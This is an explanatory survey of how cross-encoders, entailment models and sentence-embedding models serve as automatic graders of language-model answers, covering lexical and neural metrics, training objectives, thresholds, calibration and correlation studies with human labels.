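# Cross-encoders, entailment models and sentence embeddings as automatic judges of language-model answers

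## What the judges are and how their agreement with people is measured

Automatic answer grading uses a program instead of a person to judge how good an answer to a question is. Developers of language models depend on it because they test each new model on thousands of questions, and human grading is slow and expensive. The programs range from simple ones that count matching words to large language models that grade the output of other language models. Small pretrained encoders fall between these. They are networks, typically with a few hundred million parameters, that turn text into vectors or scores but don't generate text. An encoder judge is one of these networks used as a grader. It scores a candidate answer, often with the help of a reference answer that the makers of the test accept as correct.

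Grading is easy when a test limits how much answers can vary. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. Every answer had to be a stretch of text from the passage, and the researchers counted easier grading among the benefits. Grading is harder when language models answer freely. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into finding the answer in the output and comparing it with the reference. Models may introduce the same answer with "The answer is X" or "Answer: X", or write "2.00" where the reference has "2$". Instructions about format only partly help. When the researchers told 36 models to finish with the words "Final answer:", Llama-3 70B, a large open model from Meta, still broke the format on more than 60% of open-ended mathematics questions.

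Even when an answer is easy to find, its wording can make it hard to judge. *Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) gives the example of a question asking whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The reference is "yes". A small model correctly replied that both men were American and so shared a nationality, but its reply did not contain the word "yes". An answer can also be partly correct. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (Risch, Möller and colleagues, 2021) includes a question about the number of plant species in the Amazon region. The reference is "40,000" and the candidate answer is "tens of thousands", which human graders gave half credit.

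A judge can compare the candidate answer with a reference answer, a source document or the question itself, and what a high score means depends on the comparison. A high score against a reference suggests that the answer is correct, provided the reference is correct and complete. A high score against a source document, such as the article being summarized, suggests that the document supports the candidate's claims. One method that Risch and colleagues describe turns the answer into a statement and checks whether that statement follows from the document. A high score against the question suggests only that the answer is relevant. An answer can be fully supported by the document but address a different question, and if someone asks whether a drug is safe, "yes" and "no" are equally relevant.

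### Metrics that compare a candidate with a reference

Any score that comes from comparing a candidate with a reference answer is a reference-based metric. The oldest are lexical metrics, which count shared words or sequences of words. Exact match is the strictest: 1 if the two strings are the same, 0 otherwise. Rajpurkar and colleagues used it on SQuAD after removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and paired it with a softer score, token F1. A token is roughly a word. Token F1 ignores word order and combines two fractions:

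P (precision) = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the candidate

R (recall) = shared tokens ÷ tokens in the reference

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

If a question has several reference answers, the candidate gets its highest score against any of them. On SQuAD, human answers scored 86.8% on this measure when compared with other human answers to the same questions.

*Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes BLEU, a metric from machine translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the fraction of the candidate's runs that also occur in a reference. It caps the credit for each run at the number of times the run occurs in a single reference, so repeating a phrase beyond that adds no credit. It then multiplies the geometric mean of the four fractions by a brevity penalty, which is 1 for a candidate at least as long as the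 reference and shrinks exponentially for shorter ones. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, and researchers usually use a smoothed variant for single sentences.

ROUGE-L, a metric from summarisation research, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. The length of this sequence divided by the length of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the length of the answer gives precision. Many programs combine the two into an F1 score.

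Token overlap can score a contradiction far above a paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe in pregnancy" and a candidate says the opposite, "the drug is not safe in pregnancy". With articles dropped, the candidate has six tokens, including all five of the reference's. Precision is 5/6, recall is 1, and token F1 is 10/11, or about 0.91. Another candidate, "Pregnant women can take it without risk", means nearly the same as the reference but scores 0 because the two share no tokens ("pregnant" and "pregnancy" count as different tokens).

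| Candidate answer | Exact match | Token F1 | ROUGE-L recall | BLEU, unsmoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug is not safe in pregnancy | 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pregnant women can take it without risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dangerous answer gets perfect ROUGE-L recall because ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, and "not" falls into one. Its BLEU score is zero only because the sentence is so short that the extra word breaks every matching run of four words. That makes one of BLEU's four fractions zero, and therefore their geometric mean. If BLEU counted only single words and pairs, the dangerous answer would score 0.76 and the paraphrase would still score 0.

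Metrics built on learned representations are an attempt to give the paraphrase its due. BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced, keeps the logic of precision and recall and replaces identical words with similar ones. It runs each text through BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, or through a relative of BERT. The encoder turns every token into a vector that depends on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. Each token then takes its best match in the other text. With x for the tokens of the reference and y for those of the candidate, |x| and |y| for the numbers of tokens, and cos for cosine similarity:

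R = (1/|x|) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) · Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight than common ones. Raw scores fall in a narrow range, so they suggest rescaling them by subtracting b, the average score of randomly paired sentences, and dividing by 1 − b. This makes the scores easier to read without changing the ranking of the candidates. In the pregnancy example, nearly every token of the negated answer also appears in the reference, so the score can drop only to the extent that the added "not" lacks a good match and changes the vectors of nearby tokens.

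*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) predicts the rating a person would give instead of using the matching rule. It passes the reference and the candidate through BERT together, then applies a linear formula to the one vector that represents the whole pair. Sellam, Das and Parikh fitted both the formula and the network to human ratings.

BERTScore and BLEURT are therefore both neural and reference-based, so encoder judges and reference-based metrics overlap, which matters when comparing them. BLEURT is built like a cross-encoder (described below). BERTScore can run on the same network that serves as a bi-encoder, and Risch and colleagues tested it that way. If an encoder judge's scores closely match those of BERTScore or BLEURT, this may be partly because the underlying models are similar or identical. That explanation does not apply to a close match with ROUGE-L.

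### Bi-encoders, cross-encoders and entailment models

A bi-encoder encodes the candidate and the reference separately, producing one vector for each, so neither text can affect how the network represents the other. By default, *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) computes a text's vector by averaging the vectors of all its tokens. The score is the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and the reference's.

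A cross-encoder joins the two texts, with a separator between them, and runs them through the network as a single input. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019) explain in *Poly-encoders* that each word of one text can then draw on each word of the other at every layer, so the network can pick out the features of the first text that matter for the second. The network outputs one score for the pair. Unlike a cosine, this score can depend on the order of the texts. In *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics*, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus (2022) found a cross-encoder that scored "11" followed by "eleven" at 0.09 and "eleven" followed by "11" at 0.89.

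A cross-encoder reads both texts together, so it needs a new pass for every pair, whereas a bi-encoder computes each text's vector once and reuses it. In the standard example, from Reimers and Gurevych, finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder 49,995,000 passes, or about 65 hours on the graphics processor they assumed. A bi-encoder needs 10,000 passes, which take about five seconds, and computing the cosines takes another hundredth of a second.

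The cross-encoder's disadvantage is much smaller in plain grading, where each answer is compared with one reference. Suppose 36 systems each answer 1,000 questions, with one reference per question. The cross-encoder makes 36,000 passes, and the bi-encoder makes 37,000 on shorter texts, since it encodes each answer and each reference once. The difference becomes large when each answer is compared with many texts. If a grader checks every answer against 100 passages of source material for its question, the cross-encoder makes 3.6 million passes and the bi-encoder makes 136,000.

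An entailment model, or NLI model (for natural language inference), takes an ordered pair of texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It outputs three probabilities that add up to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither (the "neutral" label). Most entailment models that serve as judges are cross-encoders, so they differ from similarity models in their output and training, not their architecture. The order of the texts matters. "The drug is safe in pregnancy and while breastfeeding" entails "the drug is safe in pregnancy", but the shorter statement does not entail the longer one.

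To grade an answer against a reference, Balamurali and Cheng use the answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, put the question in front of each, and take the probability of entailment as the score. An answer that contains more information than the reference can therefore still pass. When an answer is checked against a source document, the document is the premise and the answer is the hypothesis. The entailment probability alone doesn't distinguish an answer that contradicts the reference from one that fails to address it, because both score low.

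The usual tool for comparing a candidate answer with the question is a relevance model, typically a cross-encoder, trained to rank passages by how well they match a search query. When used as a judge, it takes the question as the query and the candidate as the passage, and outputs a single score.

An LLM judge uses more compute than any of these. It is a generative language model prompted with the candidate answer, grading instructions, and usually the question and a reference answer. It writes a verdict, such as "True" or "False", or a mark from 1 to 10. It needs no training for the task, and it can mark a correct answer as correct even when its form is unusual. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues estimate its compute as twice the number of parameters times the number of tokens it writes, so a judge that reasons at length before its verdict uses many times more compute than one that answers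 in a word. Their encoder judge has 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor, while the LLM judges they compare it with have up to 33 billion parameters. An LLM judge's verdicts also vary with the model and the wording of the prompt.

### Measuring agreement with people

To test a judge, researchers collect human labels for a set of answers and check how closely the judge's scores follow them. The labels may be yes or no, a grade on a short scale, or a rating. Human labels are not perfectly reliable. When Risch and colleagues had people label pairs of SQuAD answers that shared no words, the correlation between labellers was only 0.61, and a judge can hardly be expected to do much better. Some studies also use a substitute for human labels. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured accuracy against a large language model's labels, after finding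 97.5% agreement between those labels and a sample of 3,212 human annotations.

When scores and labels are graded, the usual statistic is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the scores and labels fit a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's coefficient is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order counts. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of answers that the judge and people put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. A variant, tau-b, corrects for ties, which are common when people have only two or three grades to give.

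Suppose people grade four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.99. The judge puts the answers in the same order as people do, so Spearman and Kendall are both 1. Pearson is 0.89 because the judge's scores are unevenly spaced. Swapping the judge's two middle scores lowers Pearson to 0.82, Spearman to 0.80 and Kendall to 0.67. Because the same mistake lowers Kendall the most, a Kendall coefficient from one study is not directly comparable with a Spearman coefficient from another.

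The choice of statistic can also change which judge ranks first. Reimers and Gurevych report Spearman correlation because they consider Pearson badly suited to similarity scores. Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus add that Pearson's usual assumptions of continuous, normally distributed data do not hold for labels with three levels. When they reanalysed the data of Risch and colleagues, the cross-encoder that led on Pearson no longer led on the rank coefficients for answers with no words in common.

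Many applications need a pass-or-fail verdict, so the grader picks a threshold, often 0.5, and passes every answer that scores above it. The obvious measure is then accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human ones, but it can mislead badly. If 90 of 100 answers are right, a judge that passes all 100 is 90% accurate but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) guards against this. It is calculated from the counts of all four possible outcomes: right answers passed (TP), wrong answers failed (TN), wrong answers passed (FP) and right answers failed (FN).

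MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) ÷ √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN))

For the judge that passes everything, TN and FN are both zero, so the numerator and denominator of the MCC are both zero, and the MCC is 0 by convention. A judge that fails five of the ten wrong answers and, by mistake, five of the ninety right ones also has an accuracy of 90%, but its MCC is (85·5 − 5·5) ÷ 900, or 0.44. Real judges can also have an MCC far below their accuracy. Balamurali and Cheng tested one small LLM judge whose accuracy was 56% and whose MCC was 0.004.

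All of this concerns item-level agreement, which is agreement on single answers. Often the user only wants to know which of several systems is best, and then the relevant measure is system-level agreement, which compares the ranking of systems by the judge's average scores with their ranking by average human scores. System-level figures tend to be much higher, because random errors cancel in an average. Papineni and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.99 between BLEU and English-speaking raters on translations of Chinese texts, but this covered only three translation programs and two human translators, so one more system could change the figure a lot. On single sentences from a later translation benchmark, Sellam and colleagues put BLEU's average Pearson correlation with people at about 0.48.

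A judge that agrees with people on most individual answers can still rank systems incorrectly. Suppose system A answers 80% of questions correctly and system B answers 60%. A judge that gets one verdict in five wrong, at random, scores A at 68% and B at 56%, which is the right order. A second judge makes no mistakes on B but rejects 30% of A's correct answers because A is wordy. It scores A at 56% and B at 60%, so it ranks them in the wrong order even though 88% of its verdicts are correct, compared with 80% for the first judge. Errors that fall mainly on one system do occur in practice. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues graded multiple-choice answers by pattern matching, Qwen-3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell about 18 places in a field of 36.

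## What each score measures, given how the model was trained

An encoder judge's score estimates the labels in its training data. For the three common kinds of judge, people labelled how similar two sentences were, whether a passage answered a search query, or whether one sentence followed from another, rather than whether an answer was correct. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, point out that the same network, BERT, can learn whichever relation the labels capture. The meaning of a high score therefore depends mainly on the training data and the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

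### Graded similarity

Similarity models learn mainly from the STS (semantic textual similarity) Benchmark, which Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017), in *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, selected from public competitions held between 2012 and 2017. It contains 8,628 pairs of English sentences from news, image captions and web forums, including 5,749 for training. Several people rated each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning), and the label is the average of their ratings.

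Developers usually divide the labels by five so that they run from 0 to 1. With y for the label and ŷ for the model's output, a common loss is the squared error:

L = (ŷ − y)²

Expected squared error is lowest when the output is the mean of y. A well-trained similarity model therefore predicts roughly the average rating people would give the pair.

That average can be high for a wrong answer. On the STS scale, a 3 means that two sentences are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing, and dividing by five turns it into 0.6. In an answer to a question, a difference in important information is usually an error, so a model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would still score many wrong answers at 0.6. In one test pair, one sentence describes a girl in water without goggles or a swimming cap, and the other describes a girl in water with both. The raters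 gave the pair 3.0. Of five leading systems, four gave it between 4.0 and 4.8, and the other gave it 0.1.

Another dataset shows how often people rate contradictions highly. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014), in *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, had ten people judge each of about 10,000 sentence pairs for both relatedness, from 1 to 5, and entailment. Of the 712 contradictory pairs in the training half, 498 had an average relatedness between 3 and 4, 155 scored higher, and none scored below 2. These ratings are high partly because relatedness is a broader idea than similarity. Cer and colleagues give the example of "night" and "day", which are highly related but not particularly similar. The ratings are also high because Marelli and colleagues made many of the contradictions by negating a caption, so the two sentences share most of their words. A language model's wrong answers will often be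 less similar to the reference than these sentences are to each other.

STS raters also saw no question, so they had to guess which details mattered. They gave 4.0 to "The man is in a deserted field" and "The man is outside in the field", treating "deserted" as a minor detail. But if the question is whether anyone else is in the field, only the first sentence answers it.

Similarity is also symmetric, as Lin and colleagues note, meaning that one sentence is as similar to a second as the second is to the first. The cosine between two vectors is exactly symmetric. A cross-encoder trained on similarity should be approximately symmetric, although the "11" and "eleven" example shows that swapping the sentences can change its score a lot. A symmetric score cannot show whether the candidate added a detail to the reference or left one out.

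*Collective Human Opinions* collected fifteen new ratings for each of a set of STS pairs and found strong disagreement on some of them, so even the average rating has to be read with care.

*Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity* (2023) cautions that labels with the same average may not carry the same information. A label of 0.6 can mean that every rater chose 3 or that the raters split evenly between 1 and 5.

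### Passage relevance

Relevance models usually learn from MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of 8.8 million web passages and more than 500,000 training queries from the Bing search engine. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) describes how the passages were labelled. For each query, an assessor saw ten passages that Bing had found and picked one that contained an answer, or occasionally several. Nobody asked the assessors to find every such passage, or the best one. In the development set, 94% of queries have a single labelled passage, and no passage in the collection is labelled "not relevant".

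Training needs negative examples, so developers take unlabelled passages from search results and treat them as irrelevant. In monoBERT, an early relevance model that Lin and colleagues describe, the network outputs a probability s that a passage is relevant, and the loss is:

L = −Σ log(s) over labelled passages − Σ log(1 − s) over sampled negatives

This loss pushes s up for passages that contain an answer and down for the rest. Some of the negatives share the query's topic without answering it, so a well-trained model should score such text lower. It may also give a low score to "in Paris" as an answer to a question about a date. But the labels don't separate true answers from false ones. An assessor could have picked a passage that calls a drug safe or one that calls it dangerous, since both contain an answer, so a fluent, specific but false answer resembles the positive examples.

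A low score is also weak evidence that an answer is bad, because many of the passages sampled as negatives are good ones that no assessor labelled. Arabzadeh and colleagues took 5,112 queries for which a neural ranker had put an unlabelled passage first, and asked crowd workers to compare that passage with the labelled one. The workers preferred the unlabelled passage for 2,996 queries (59%).

The most effective relevance models, according to *Rank-DistiLLM* (2024), use a listwise loss, which compares one labelled passage with a set of sampled negatives for the same query. In a common form, with z for the raw score of each passage and z₊ for that of the labelled one:

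L = −log( exp(z₊) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

Adding 10 to every score for a query multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore constrains only the differences between the scores of passages for the same query. A grader who applies a single pass mark to answers to many different questions relies on the absolute level of the scores, which this loss doesn't constrain.

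In one direct comparison, cross-encoders trained on similarity did not consistently outperform those trained on relevance at scoring similarity. Kainz, Labek and Viviani (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Encoders for Semantic Similarity Assessment in Psychological Questionnaires*, tested seven models trained on similarity and five trained on relevance for retrieval. They used each model to score the similarity of items from two personality questionnaires, then checked how well the scores predicted correlations in the responses of 502 German-speaking participants. With the items in English, the similarity models explained between 17% and 34% of the variance. Two relevance models trained only on English MS MARCO data explained 1% and 3%, but a multilingual relevance model from Cohere explained 37%, the most of any model. With the items in German, the two groups averaged about 19% each.

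Kainz and colleagues conclude that the training objective alone does not explain the differences, and they also cite the languages and other details of training. But their study has little bearing on correctness because they ignored the sign of the correlations. Two items with opposite meanings counted as strongly related if people who agreed with one tended to reject the other.

### Three-way entailment

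Entailment data are better suited to grading because they have a separate label for contradiction. Marelli and colleagues define sentence A as entailing sentence B if B cannot be false when A is true, and as contradicting B if B is false whenever A is true. In practice, annotators apply a less strict test, which Lin and colleagues describe as whether a person reading A would infer that B is most likely true.

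The standard training set is MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from several genres of text. An earlier set, SNLI, has 570,000 (*A Puzzle-Based Dataset for Natural Language Inference*, 2021). Later models often train on mixtures of datasets. For example, one of the models that Chen and Eger (2023) turned into a metric in *MENLI* was trained on MultiNLI, SNLI, FEVER (claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia) and ANLI (deliberately difficult pairs). The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the annotators' label.

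The entailment probability estimates whether the premise supports the hypothesis. An answer can be true without that support. *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?* (Chen, Choi and Durrett, 2021) gives an example in which the question is who plays the bad guy in the television series The Good Place. The answer, Ted Danson, is correct, but the entailment model rejects it because the premise says that Danson plays Michael but not that Michael is the bad guy.

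Because entailment depends on the order of the texts, the choice of premise decides which errors the judge can catch. Suppose the reference is "Patients should take one tablet twice a day with food". The medicine's leaflet says the same and adds that patients should swallow the tablet whole. One candidate repeats the reference and adds the true detail "and swallow it whole". Another leaves out "with food". A third repeats the reference and adds the false detail "and crush it first". An ideal entailment model would give these labels, with the premise to the left of each arrow:

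| Candidate answer | Candidate → reference | Reference → candidate | Leaflet → candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a true detail | Entailment | Neutral | Entailment |
| Omits a required detail | Neutral | Entailment | Entailment |
| Adds a false detail | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |

When the candidate is the premise, the judge checks whether the answer contains everything in the reference. This suits questions with a short reference, where a fuller answer is welcome, but it also passes the answer that adds the instruction to crush the tablet. When the reference is the premise, the judge checks whether the answer goes beyond the reference. This fails both the true addition and the false one and passes the incomplete answer, so it is suitable only if the reference is exhaustive and omissions don't matter.

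Only a check against the leaflet can separate the true addition from the false one. The leaflet has to be the premise, because no short answer entails a whole document. The incomplete answer also passes this check, since everything in it is true. To grade both completeness and accuracy, a grader needs to check whether the candidate entails the reference and whether the document entails the candidate.

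Averaging the entailment probabilities for the two directions between candidate and reference doesn't solve the problem. If the model gives entailment a probability of 0.96 where it holds and 0.04 where it doesn't, all three candidates average 0.50. Taking the lower of the two probabilities gives all three 0.04. That is right if the aim is strict equivalence, as in translation, but too harsh for most question answering.

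Chen and Eger compared these options empirically. They tried five formulas based on the probabilities of entailment (e), neutral (n) and contradiction (c), such as e alone and e − c, in each direction and averaged over both. For translations, e averaged over both directions was a good general choice. For summaries compared with a reference, e − c worked best with the candidate as the premise. For summaries compared with the source document, −c worked best with the document as the premise. This formula penalises only contradictions, so an invented claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts would not lower a summary's score. Chen and Eger ranked the formulas partly on the same benchmarks they then used to evaluate the resulting metrics. They acknowledge this problem and address it with a separate check on held-out datasets.

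### Why the judge needs the question

Some reference answers can't be interpreted without the question. Suppose the reference is "yes" and the candidate is "The drug harms the fetus". The candidate is right if the question was "Is the drug dangerous in pregnancy?" and wrong if it was "Is the drug safe in pregnancy?" The candidate and reference are the same in both cases, so a judge that is given only those two strings must score the right and wrong answers the same, however well it was trained. Entailment models have a further problem, because "yes" by itself is neither true nor false, so nothing can entail it.

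One remedy is to put the question in front of both texts, as Balamurali and Cheng did. Another is to merge the question and the short answer into a statement, so that "yes" becomes "The drug is dangerous in pregnancy". Chen and colleagues trained a separate language model with three billion parameters to do this. The rewriting worked better in their tests than joining the question to the answer, but it requires running a model much larger than the judge.

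Adding the question to both inputs of a similarity model probably makes every pair more alike, because both inputs then begin with the same words. Scores may cluster near the top of the scale. If so, a pass mark chosen for answers without the question would be too low.

### From a raw score to a verdict

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw number called a logit for each label. Logits can be negative or greater than 1, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

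pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax converts logits of 2 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction into 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. Models with a single output usually apply a similar function, the sigmoid, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z)), to their logit z, though some relevance models return the logit itself.

There are at least two natural ways to turn the probabilities of three labels into a verdict, and they can disagree. A grader can pass an answer if entailment is the most likely label, or only if its probability is at least 0.5. If the probabilities are 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction, the answer passes under the first rule and fails under the second.

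A threshold of 0.5 has no special meaning when the score estimates similarity or relevance, even if the score is called a probability. The invented scores below are for two judges that both rank every right answer above every wrong one.

| Answer | Human verdict | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 2 | Right | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Right | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Wrong | 0.81 | 0.09 |
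| 5 | Wrong | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| 6 | Wrong | 0.63 | 0.01 |

At a cut of 0.5, judge A passes all six answers and judge B fails all six. Both have an accuracy of 50% and an MCC of 0. With a cut of 0.85 for judge A and 0.15 for judge B, both classify all six answers correctly. Reporting only accuracy at 0.5 would therefore make both judges look useless, while reporting only rank correlation would hide that neither works until its cut is adjusted.

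Competitions for similarity models don't reveal the problem, because Pearson correlation ignores the scale of the scores. Some of the systems that Cer and colleagues evaluated returned scores from about 0 to 1 when the labels ran from 0 to 5, and this didn't lower their correlation. Even after rescaling, about a fifth of the scores from the best English systems differed from the human rating by more than one point (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

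The remedy is to collect human verdicts on a sample of answers and choose the cut that best matches them, for example the one with the highest MCC. The sample has to be separate from the answers used to report the judge's performance. It also has to be large enough to show which cut is better. In the table, any cut between 0.81 and 0.88 classifies all six answers correctly for judge A, so they give no reason to prefer one over another.

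Calibration goes further and turns the score into a usable probability. A judge is calibrated if, among answers that it scores at 0.8, about 80% are right. A simple method is to fit two numbers, a and b, to the labelled sample:

p(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

As long as a is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, and a calibrated probability of 0.5 corresponds to a raw score of −b/a. Chen and colleagues used a version with two inputs, the entailment probability and the answering system's own confidence, and fitted it on 100 labelled examples. Token F1 was 87.1 on the fifth of questions with the highest combined score, compared with 81.6 when they selected questions by the answering system's confidence alone. Their entailment model had also trained on pairs made from question-answering data. Models trained only on standard entailment data did poorly when used alone to decide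 which answers to trust.

Calibration can't add information that the score lacks. Marelli and colleagues tried word overlap as a baseline, with thresholds fitted on the training data. The overlap score correlated at 0.63 with human relatedness ratings, but its accuracy on the entailment labels was 56.2%, slightly worse than the 56.7% from always guessing "neutral".

The right threshold also depends on how common wrong answers are. The MultiNLI model that Chen and colleagues tested was 90.2% accurate on held-out entailment pairs. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, it accepted 82.5% of the reference answers and rejected 78.5% of the answers that a system gave to unanswerable questions. If the same rates held for 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, the model would reject about 158 right answers and 79 wrong ones, so two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes. A developer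 who discards every rejected answer might want a lower threshold, while someone screening medical advice might accept the mistaken rejections.

None of this helps if the words needed to judge the answer are cut from the input. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, counting both texts and the separators, and Lin and colleagues note that working systems often cut the input shorter to save time. BERT often splits a word into several tokens, such as four for "adversarial", so the limit usually allows fewer than 512 words. If a language model reasons at length and gives its answer in the last line, cutting off the end removes the answer, and the judge scores only the reasoning.

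Newer encoders accept much longer inputs, but the training pairs for entailment are mostly single sentences. Chen and Eger call this a bottleneck when the premise is a whole article. Chen and colleagues avoided long premises by using only the sentence that contained the answer and rewriting it to make sense on its own, for instance replacing "the series" with the series' name. Skipping the rewriting lowered performance on all five of their datasets. Other methods split the document into sentences, score each one and combine the results.

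## Correlation studies of short factual answers compared with a reference

Researchers have tested encoder judges most thoroughly on short factual answers, such as names, dates and numbers. The reference is only a few words long, and people usually agree on whether a candidate matches it. The studies from 2021 and 2022 mostly graded phrases that people or programs had copied from Wikipedia. Later studies graded the replies of chat models, where the answer may be one phrase among several sentences.

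### Cross-encoders trained on similarity

Risch and colleagues gave the name SAS (semantic answer similarity) to a cross-encoder trained on the STS Benchmark, with no further training on answers. For German, they trained a second model on a machine translation of the benchmark. They compared SAS with seven other metrics on 942 answer pairs from SQuAD, 425 from GermanQuAD (a German counterpart) and 3,658 from NQ-open, a set of questions people had typed into Google.

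Each pair has a label of 0, 1 or 2. For SQuAD and GermanQuAD, 0 means the two answers are dissimilar, 1 means they are similar but one is less detailed, and 2 means they have the same meaning. Two of the researchers labelled each pair and a third broke ties. The NQ-open labels came from an earlier competition, where people marked each system's answer as definitely incorrect, possibly correct or definitely correct.

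Risch and colleagues then split each dataset by whether the two answers shared any words. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human labels.

| Metric | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, shared words | GermanQuAD, no shared words | GermanQuAD, shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
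| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Bi-encoder | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| BERTScore on the bi-encoder's network | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| One labeller against another | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | – | – |

Token F1's correlation of 0.00 in the columns without shared words follows from how the pairs were grouped. Those columns contain only pairs with an F1 of 0, and because F1 never varies there, Pearson's formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which the results report as zero. The labels do vary within the group, so F1 misses real differences. But the fair comparison between F1 and SAS is on pairs that share words, where SAS has a correlation of 0.75 against 0.60 for F1 on SQuAD, and 0.54 against 0.37 on NQ-open.

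SAS's 0.75 is measured against the majority vote, in which some individual mistakes cancel out, whereas the labellers' 0.68 is measured between two individuals. SAS's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person.

The SQuAD results measure similarity rather than correctness. Both answers in each SQuAD pair are reference answers that people gave to the same question. Yet Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus, who reanalysed the data in 2022, found that 57% of the pairs are labelled "dissimilar". A judge that reproduced those labels perfectly would often reject an accepted answer because it didn't resemble another accepted answer.

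NQ-open is closer to a grader's task, because one answer in each pair comes from a question-answering system and the label records whether it is right. SAS does much worse there, and 85% of the pairs are in the harder group, where the two answers share no words. Marking every answer in that group wrong would work better than F1's zero correlation suggests. It would be right about 80% of the time, based on the number of definitely incorrect pairs that Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus report.

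SAS has little advantage in rank correlation when the answers share no words. After removing duplicates and vague questions, Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus found a Spearman correlation of 0.20 for SAS in this group, 0.21 for the bi-encoder and 0.16 for ROUGE-L. When the answers shared words, SAS reached 0.65, compared with 0.45 for the bi-encoder and 0.46 for ROUGE-L.

Mustafazade and Ebbinghaus sorted by hand the NQ-open answers that people had marked definitely correct but SAS had scored close to zero. The largest group involved names of people and places, along with synonyms and different ways of referring to the same thing. For a question about the man in black in *The Dark Tower*, the reference is "Randall Flagg" and the candidate is "Walter Padick", another name for the same character. Nothing in the two strings shows this, and a model trained to compare the meanings of news sentences and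 captions is unlikely to have learned it.

The researchers tried to fix the problem by training the bi-encoder on 39,593 pairs of names of American public figures. Of these, 14,131 paired two names for the same person, and the rest were random pairs scored with the cross-encoder. On NQ-open, the bi-encoder's Spearman correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.25 for answer pairs that shared no words and from 0.45 to 0.50 for pairs that did. The gain is small, perhaps because learning two names for one person doesn't help the model match another person's names. Numbers and dates also caused errors, but removing every question with a number in its reference answer lowered SAS's correlation on NQ-open.

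### Training on answer equivalence

A judge can also learn from labels closer to what a grader wants to know. For *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) collected 23,260 ratings of SQuAD answers. Raters saw the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference and a system's answer, and decided whether the system's answer could replace the reference without leaving out important information or adding anything misleading or superfluous.

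This relation is asymmetric, because an answer can add a relevant detail and pass but fails if it drops one. It also depends on the question. For "What types of teachers are retiring the most?", the candidate "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" because the question already mentions teachers. Token F1 for that pair is 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.84 for a wrong answer about computational complexity theory, "P is not equal to NP", compared with the reference "NP is not equal to co-NP".

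The raters saw only answers that did not match a reference exactly, and accepted 55% of them. When several people rated the same answer, two randomly chosen ratings agreed 92% of the time. These ratings are much more consistent than the similarity labels of Risch and colleagues.

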